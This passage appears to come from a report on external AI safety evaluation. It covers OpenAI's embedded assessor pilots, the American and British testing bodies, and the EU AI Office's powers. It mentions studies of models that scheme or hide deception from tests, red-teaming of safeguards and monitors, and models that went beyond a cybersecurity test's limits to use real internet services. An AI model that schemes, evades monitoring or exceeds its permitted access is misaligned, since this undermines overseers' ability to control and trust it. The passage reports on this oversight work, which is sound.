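*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms on which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is assessing the company. Transluce's staff have six weeks on site from early December and can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so it helps decide whether its own assessors are independent enough.

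The ban on publishing results about internal models is more serious, because an unreleased model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but missed deception in an internal one, it could publish only the first result. It could say that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions, but readers would have to guess how.

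The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, and Transluce can appeal to the committee against redactions. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026). The campaigners welcome this but doubt that the foundation oversees the business as independently as its agreements with state attorneys general were meant to ensure. Appealing to the committee is better than appealing to a product manager, but the appeal is still decided inside OpenAI.

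OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misbehaviour. It covers one large training run, within which METR can set its own priorities, examine intermediate versions of the model and run experiments. Studying that run may reveal a lot about how misbehaviour develops, which the August inquiry could not examine, but it can't show whether the same problem occurs elsewhere.

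### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo, which specialises in studying whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. It will look for signs of covert resistance in training, tests and everyday internal use, and assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It agreed not to withhold anything just because it might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

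The team may speak only to employees on a list OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that such conversations are how outsiders discover their blind spots. Someone who knows about a neglected problem may well not be on a list approved in advance.

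Before publishing what employees say, Apollo must also either establish the point independently or get OpenAI to attest to it formally. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo has the system's logs, it can check them and publish the finding, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but cannot publish what the engineer said.

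This rule has some merit because an engineer may be mistaken, and a formal statement would be more reliable than office talk and more damaging to OpenAI if wrong. But a request for attestation also reveals to OpenAI that somebody has talked, and because the list of approved employees is short, OpenAI may easily work out who. After the October dismissals, staff might reasonably prefer to say nothing. An independent channel for confirming such statements would reduce this problem, but OpenAI has only described a process in which it confirms them itself.

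Apollo has its own reasons to accept these limits. It has often worked with OpenAI, including on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, and an assessor can find it awkward to criticise people it expects to write papers with again. But Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it might gain customers from evidence that companies' existing safeguards are weak. Neither interest shows that its findings will be wrong.

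On 29 September, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders needed access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted much less. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain publicly what it could not examine an essential part of the deal. That right is valuable because a report that admits its gaps is less likely to reassure people falsely, but disclosure doesn't fill those gaps. By December, researchers at Nightingale were warning that the restrictions might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

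### Altman's promise and OpenAI's reply

Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Von Arx noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but added that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

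Some of the critics have interests of their own. OpenAI had dismissed Korbak six weeks earlier, and the parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing the company over copyright, as the magazine discloses. But the assessors' published terms support the critics' main complaint, so readers hardly need to trust the critics to accept it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. It also says assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for checking its safety claims. OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

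The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start with pilots and to give different assessors different terms, but it doesn't explain why the pilots fell short of Altman's promise. He had used employees' access as the comparison, and OpenAI needs no industry standard to know what its own employees can read and whom they can talk to. Anthropic had already given six METR staff close to that level of access a month earlier.

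OpenAI has a reason to worry about leaks through METR in particular, because METR's staff also work inside its main competitor. Rules on devices, cooling-off periods and separate teams could address much of that risk while still letting assessors read internal messages. But fear of leaks is a poor reason for some limits, such as stopping an assessor from speaking to an unlisted employee in the same building, under the same duty of confidentiality.

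### Goodfire's ties

The company Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Its skills are scarce and useful for detecting deception. According to OpenAI's announcement, Goodfire will help monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

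Goodfire's work is useful, but Mowshowitz is right that it looks much like a contractor's. A company that helps repair a system is poorly placed to tell the public later that the repairs failed, so counting Goodfire as one of four independent assessors makes the programme look larger than it is.

Goodfire also has financial ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI, the industry's main rivals. Anthropic invested in it in 2025. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. Anthropic, now a shareholder, could benefit from bad news about OpenAI. Goodfire's owners also have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in case they later decide to sell.

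The second interest could be very large. Suppose that a sale would bring Goodfire's owners $1 billion more than the company is otherwise worth, and that a damaging public report would reduce the chance of a sale by one percentage point. Both numbers are invented. The expected cost of the report would be

0.01 × $1,000,000,000 = $10,000,000,

or more than 30 times the $300,000 in the earlier example of an evaluator with a yearly contract. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that its founders care about more than a quick sale. It doesn't remove the conflict, because the founders could accept a later offer and other shareholders might want them to.

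The two ties could bias Goodfire in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. Anthropic's stake might make Goodfire more likely to notice a flaw, while hopes of a sale to OpenAI make it less likely to publish one. OpenAI would then get an excellent private report, but the public version would be bland. Goodfire could reduce this risk by disclosing the size of Anthropic's holding and promising not to discuss a sale to OpenAI during the assessment or for a fixed period afterwards. OpenAI could also give the full findings to another assessor without such ties.

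## The American and British government testing bodies

Apollo, Transluce and METR examine OpenAI's models on terms that OpenAI accepted and could decline to renew. A government can hire its own experts and pay them from taxes, so no company can cut off their income. The United States and Britain have both done this since 2023. But neither country's testing body has legal power over the companies, so both still need a company's permission to see an unreleased model. In 2026 the American government also removed a director of its testing body after four days and told the staff to stop publishing their assessments.

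### What the American centre does

President Joe Biden's administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, as ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president's preferred term for AI.

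The centre's role changed along with its name in 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the government. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also looks for hidden flaws in foreign models and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objects that the original institute was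 also supposed to work with universities and civil society, though even then it often gave too little attention to their concerns about discrimination.

These duties can conflict. For example, the centre might find a serious flaw in an American model while a foreign government is deciding whether to restrict that model. Publishing the flaw would protect users but hurt a company that the centre is supposed to defend abroad. The staff would face this problem even if none of them had ever worked for or owned shares in an AI company.

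Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the centre. Transformer, which wants a stronger centre, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker connected to the Anthropic shareholder Dustin Moskovitz.

### Money, pay and staff

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so its budget for the year is about $15 million. The think tank IFP estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do the whole job. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. IFP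 based its estimates partly on conversations with people at evaluation organisations, some of which might win contracts from a better-funded centre.

IFP's model assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. With overheads, each employee costs about $350,000. The whole budget would therefore pay for

$15,000,000 ÷ $350,000 ≈ 43

people at that level, with nothing left for outside contracts or computing. METR, which is about as large, advertises salaries two and a half times as high. NIST can pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary maximum, and IFP thinks it will have to.

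The centre has still attracted some very skilled people. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, led alignment work at OpenAI and later ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He is useful to the government because he knows how a frontier company works, which he could have learned in few other places. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, says more generally in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

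### Two unknown flaws in an OpenAI product

In July 2025 a team from the centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The team had early access, which helped it understand the product, and later attacked the released version. It found two flaws that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

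The team at first thought the flaws were harmless, and realised they were serious only after combining its members' knowledge of ordinary computer security and AI agents. OpenAI's own engineers had the code, the design documents and much more time, so the discovery is good evidence that skilled outsiders can find what the builders have missed.

The evidence is strongest for computer security, and customers were already using the product. It is weaker evidence that the same team could judge whether an unreleased model hides its intentions. OpenAI is also the main source for the story. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gives few details of its own and refers readers to the companies' posts. A company has much more reason to publicise a flaw that it fixed in a day than a test that ended in a dispute.

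### Collin Burns's four days as director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns to run the centre. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, and some senior people in the White House had not known about the appointment in advance. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

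Burns, the new director, had a real conflict of interest, because the centre tests Anthropic's models and he would have been judging his former colleagues' recent work. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. That would remove the most obvious financial stake, but it would leave friendships, loyalties and the possibility of returning to the company. Recusing himself from decisions about Anthropic would have kept him out of some of the centre's most important work, because the company's Mythos was the model that worried the government most that spring. A careful employer might have chosen someone else for these reasons.

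However, the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had told the Pentagon that its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. Some officials thought Burns was removed because of it, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times. Ball thought the White House had obviously removed Burns for his association with Anthropic, and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal".

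The quarrel explains the decision better than a concern for impartiality does. The Commerce Department did not mention a conflict of interest when it explained the change. Christiano, who had worked for OpenAI, kept his senior post. If the White House had wanted to manage conflicts, it would presumably have set a rule for former employees of every company and applied it before Burns moved across the country. But some of the officials who objected to Burns may have had both motives.

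The episode probably also made hiring harder. The centre pays far less than the companies, so it has to persuade researchers to take a pay cut for public service. Anyone considering the move now knows that they could leave a company for the centre and have the government withdraw the new job within a week because of where they used to work.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had spent nearly four years at the research nonprofit MITRE. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* reports that before that he directed the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research. He knew the government much better than Burns did and had no comparable tie to a frontier company, but he lacked Burns's recent experience inside two such companies.

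### The halt in publication

In May 2026 White House officials told the centre to take down an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, in an executive order on advanced AI, President Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

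About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the order. The staff could still test models and advise other agencies. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing, and complained that the order had given a new group work the centre was already doing.

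Security is one argument for some secrecy. A detailed public report on which model is best at breaking into computers might help a criminal choose one, and the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that a civilian office does not. But the government could have removed the dangerous details from each report instead of stopping them all. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June to ask that the centre be allowed to publish as much as possible. In the letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he praises the NSA's expertise and argues that the two bodies should work together, because published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

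The halt was apparently not complete. NIST's website carries an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. If the centre is allowed to publish criticism of Chinese models but nothing about American ones, its published work will make American companies look better than they deserve. One assessment is not enough to establish that such a policy exists, and the centre may have had special permission to publish it.

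OpenAI sided with the centre. In early June it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and it talked to officials about preserving the centre's power. OpenAI had good reasons to support a body that tests its products by attacking them. The centre had found flaws in its product at public expense and worked by voluntary agreement, whereas security agencies might judge a model risky and slow its release. We therefore can't infer much from OpenAI's support about how demanding the centre's testing is. The company and the public could both benefit from a skilled civilian body, but the company had an additional reason to want one without legal powers.

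### How much influence the centre had

The government's action against Anthropic tested how much the centre's expertise counted. On the night of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to take its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, offline. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Officials also worried about a way around the models' safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reported to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

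The centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people with influence over the president. That judgement fits the decision to impose the controls, but the centre had more effect on the decision to lift them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an American official as saying that the centre and the NSA found Anthropic's proposed changes inadequate, which led to further fixes before the models returned on 1 July.

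Anthropic therefore had to respond to an unwelcome finding from government testers before it could sell its best models again. METR has never had that kind of power over a company. But the centre had it only because Commerce had already imposed the export controls, which officials with no technical role could have lifted regardless of the test results.

### Fall's resignation and the move towards the White House

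Fall resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, so any connection to the publication halt is a guess. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, also became the centre's acting director. Earlier that month, the White House had left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of security flaws across the government, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

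In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

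By 8 November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The centre still had no permanent head. In August, Congress had begun asking why the centre no longer published its reports. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

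The defenders have a point, since the centre's distance from the White House had not given it much influence in June. But an informal arrangement makes interference harder to detect. Congress can ask to see a formal White House order to change a report, but a request made in conversation may leave no record. Staff may also start to leave out awkward findings without being asked. METR described similar pressure in its dealings with companies.

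Later in November the White House replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, who had been the Pentagon's chief information officer and a senior cybersecurity executive at Unilever. A person familiar with the change said Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Senators had raised his lack of experience before they confirmed him. Cairncross, who had little technical background, had helped decide for several months what some of the government's best technical specialists could publish.

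### David Sacks as accuser and investor

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that would hurt its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line for Anthropic's opponents and judged that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the dangers.

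Sincerity doesn't fully answer the accusation, because people can honestly favour a rule that also makes them richer. There is some evidence of influence under the previous administration. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, an adviser to Biden, brought in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The ties may be a conflict of interest, but they don't establish capture by themselves. Since Trump returned to office, policy has done little to help Anthropic. The government labelled the company a security risk and kept its best models off the market for nearly three weeks.

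Sacks deserves the same scrutiny. Investors in AI companies often gain when products reach the market quickly, and those who back Anthropic's competitors may gain when the government restricts Anthropic. His interests would give him a reason to dislike both strict testing and Anthropic's warnings, though he may still be right about either. He and Sriram Krishnan, the other main adviser at the time, were experts in technology investment, not in the technical evaluation of models.

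After leaving office, Sacks persuaded Trump to delay signing the June order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*. The newspaper adds that people outside the government do not face the same ethical constraints on conflicts of interest. Trump eventually signed a compromise, under which the government would see a model up to 30 days before its release instead of 90. Sacks had argued that a voluntary system could become one in which companies needed the government's permission to release a model. His argument looked stronger a few weeks later, when Anthropic needed several agencies' approval to put its models back on the market, though the government had imposed this requirement through export controls rather than the testing order.

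Sacks now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has commissioned to write a report on the risks of AI. The simplest safeguard would be to list in the report every member's relevant investments and the parts from which members recused themselves. Ryan Baasch of the White House's National Economic Council still argues for Sacks's approach, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

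### What the White House Accord leaves to the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump met the leaders of the main AI companies and presented the White House Accord. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The promises are voluntary, and the document signalled that no regulation would follow for now. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

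A company can therefore choose its evaluator and negotiate the evaluator's access, time and right to publish. In an example from NPR, SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release but received four, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to the AEF-1 checklist. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, and the public knows this because SecureBio chose to disclose it.

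The word "independent" also needs a definition. In mid-September Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate it from inside. Another part of Accenture helps Anthropic win business customers for its AI tools. A critical evaluation could damage those sales, a clear conflict of interest that the two companies' press releases did not address. Nothing in the promise seems to stop a company from counting such a firm as its independent evaluator.

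The government's own testers would be well placed to check these arrangements because no company pays them, but their role has become less clear. Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to set up their own evaluations.

### Britain's taskforce and its ties

Britain's testing body began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small group inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and later became the AI Security Institute. The taskforce recruited well-known specialists, and critics soon objected to their connections. *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, an investigation by the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens published in Byline Times, described several of these connections.

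| Person | Role | Tie described in the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Co-founder of an investment firm, on sabbatical; DeepMind's co-founders had invested in it |
| Yoshua Bengio | Member of the taskforce | Founder of Mila, which received $10 million from Google in three grants between 2016 and 2022 |
| David Krueger | Expert researcher | About $2.3 million from organisations in the effective altruism movement |
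| Paul Christiano | Member of the taskforce | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; his research centre was also a partner of the government |

The ties differ a lot in strength. Clifford's firm had taken money from people whose company the taskforce would examine, which is a direct financial connection. Google's grants went to a large institute, not to Bengio personally, and he has not been lenient towards the companies since. Krueger's money came from a philanthropic movement that worries about catastrophic risks from AI. That funding might lead him to give those risks too much attention, which is a different bias from favouring a company. The Citizens also had its own political view, that the taskforce's focus on future dangers suited large technology companies because it drew attention away from harm they were already causing.

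The government said that Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, had to identify and deal with any business interests that might conflict, or seem to conflict, with his duties. The department's normal conflict-of-interest policy would cover all other appointments, and its usual rules on outside jobs would apply when members left. The Citizens asked what this meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, but the department did not reply. It may have handled every case properly, but outsiders could not tell. A list of each member's shares and the decisions they stood aside from would have answered the questions without excluding anyone. Christiano later moved to the American centre with the same knowledge and history.

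### Nearly six times the money

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press says that the American budget is about one-eighth of the British one. The figures agree fairly well once the loan is taken into account, since Transformer includes it and the Associated Press does not:

6 × $15 million = $90 million

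8 × $10 million = $80 million

Both comparisons therefore imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to devote the same share of its government budget to the work. If Congress approved the $27 million the White House requested for 2027, Britain would still spend about three times as much.

The staff comparison is harder to check. If it is right, the British institute has nearly twice as much money per employee. Some of this money funds work outside the institute, which is one of METR's donors.

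The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it has better connections within its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. These connections help its findings reach people who can act on them but might also make it harder for the institute to contradict the government.

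### What OpenAI let the British testers see

In May 2025 the institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. Outside researchers who do such testing without an invitation risk having their accounts banned, but OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned the institute's testers.

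The institute's team included experts in attacking AI systems and experts in biology. It met OpenAI's staff about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August, and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI used them to change its products, its enforcement and the training of its monitoring models. The company says that the testers' access let them find some failures that would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. The testers therefore needed both their expertise and more access than a customer can buy.

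By the end of the work, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It was probably right, but it had helped strengthen them, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice. OpenAI also chose how to describe that judgement in its post. The final assessment could have been more convincing if it had come from a team at the institute that had not worked on the fixes.

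More recent documents suggest that the British testers are still more productive. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several flaws that the British institute found and none that the American centre found. However, the companies write these reports and decide which findings to mention. The American centre may have shared some results confidentially, as it presumably did when it rejected Anthropic's first fixes in June.

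The British institute has also reported a problem with its own work. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and another company went beyond the intended limits of one of its cybersecurity tests and used real services on the internet. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of detecting this. OpenAI (2026) says the institute informed it six days later. The institute published its own account and admitted that it had not told the models clearly how they were allowed to use the internet, which may have contributed to the problem.

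## The European Union's AI Office and its outside experts

The American and British testing bodies need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over the companies. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

### What the office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to hand over its technical documentation and any other information it needs to check that the company is obeying the act. If that is not enough, Article 92 allows the office to evaluate the model, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this for it. The office can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as a biological attack or a loss of human control.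 It can then order the company to reduce a risk or, in the most extreme case, to withdraw the model, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A company can incur the maximum fine for withholding documents or access, even if its model is safe.

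In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out what access to a model means. The Commission can demand the same access that the company's employees have, including the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. It can also make the company switch off any logging of the testers' activity. Anthropic gave METR's embedded staff less access than this, withholding details of model architecture. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the company appears to have broken the act and there is a risk of serious damage.

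The companies' duties began in August 2025, and the office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments delayed the act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The amendments did not delay the office's powers over general-purpose models.

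The office intends to start with talks rather than fines. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says that it may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. Forkast reports that the office has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If that is right, the office is already using legal orders to collect evidence while the talks continue. The talks also differ from METR's negotiations with the same companies, because a company that leaves the talks with the office can expect a legal demand for the information it refused to share.

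### Staff and pay

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that most people in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units had 71 people in total in August 2026, and that the Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring the total to about 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the two units needed at least 200.

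The safety unit is therefore slightly larger than METR, but it must enforce a law as well as study models. It also pays much less. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, taxed at low rates, while METR offers up to about $500,000. Applicants must be EU citizens and may wait months for a decision, and some take other jobs in the meantime. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts, and at least two of the office's staff moved there in 2025.

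The office has still recruited some people with relevant experience, including Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. Its most senior scientific post, lead scientific adviser, took much longer to fill. Applications closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant the following autumn. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, now holds it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

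### Who shaped the code of practice

The act states many of the companies' duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and will send more requests for information to companies that don't sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta did not.

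The Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, as Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. But the companies that develop the models also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that this was because the code was mainly addressed to them.

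Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting through interviews and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes how about 350 other organisations took part. They had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. During meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the campaigners that participants were promised minutes of the companies' workshops but never received them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, and heard there that only minor changes were still possible.

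A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for the companies. Some in industry saw the opposite imbalance. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, and a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, objected that members of civil society led the working groups. Google was right about the numbers, but a company with a private workshop has little need to win a vote on which questions get answered.

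The drafts moved towards what the companies wanted. The second draft separated systemic risks, which companies would have to assess, from additional risks, which they could consider. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to go on the optional list, and the third draft put it there. The third draft also replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about them. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025 to express "grave concern" that the drafts were watering down the act, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

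These changes come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The act provides an account of the public interest, the companies plainly intended the shift, and the text moved in their direction. It is harder to show that the companies caused the shift, because the chairs may have found the arguments persuasive and the American government was also pressing the Commission over the code. The final version was also better for the critics than the third draft. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Benifei said the code contained important protections for fundamental rights and copyright, though the companies had won "important concessions".

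The companies' expertise justified some of their extra access, because they know better than anyone how long a test takes or what a safeguard costs. But engineers have no special authority on policy questions, such as whether companies must look for illegal discrimination. Lawyers and rights groups knew at least as much as the companies about discrimination, and authors and publishers knew at least as much about copyright.

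Besides their knowledge, the companies had leverage because the code would have been useless if nobody signed it. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and one civil society participant thought the drafters would give the companies "enough to get them to sign". Although the Commission can now demand documents without anyone's consent, it needed companies to agree to the code, which describes how they should meet their duties.

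### Consultants with clients in the industry

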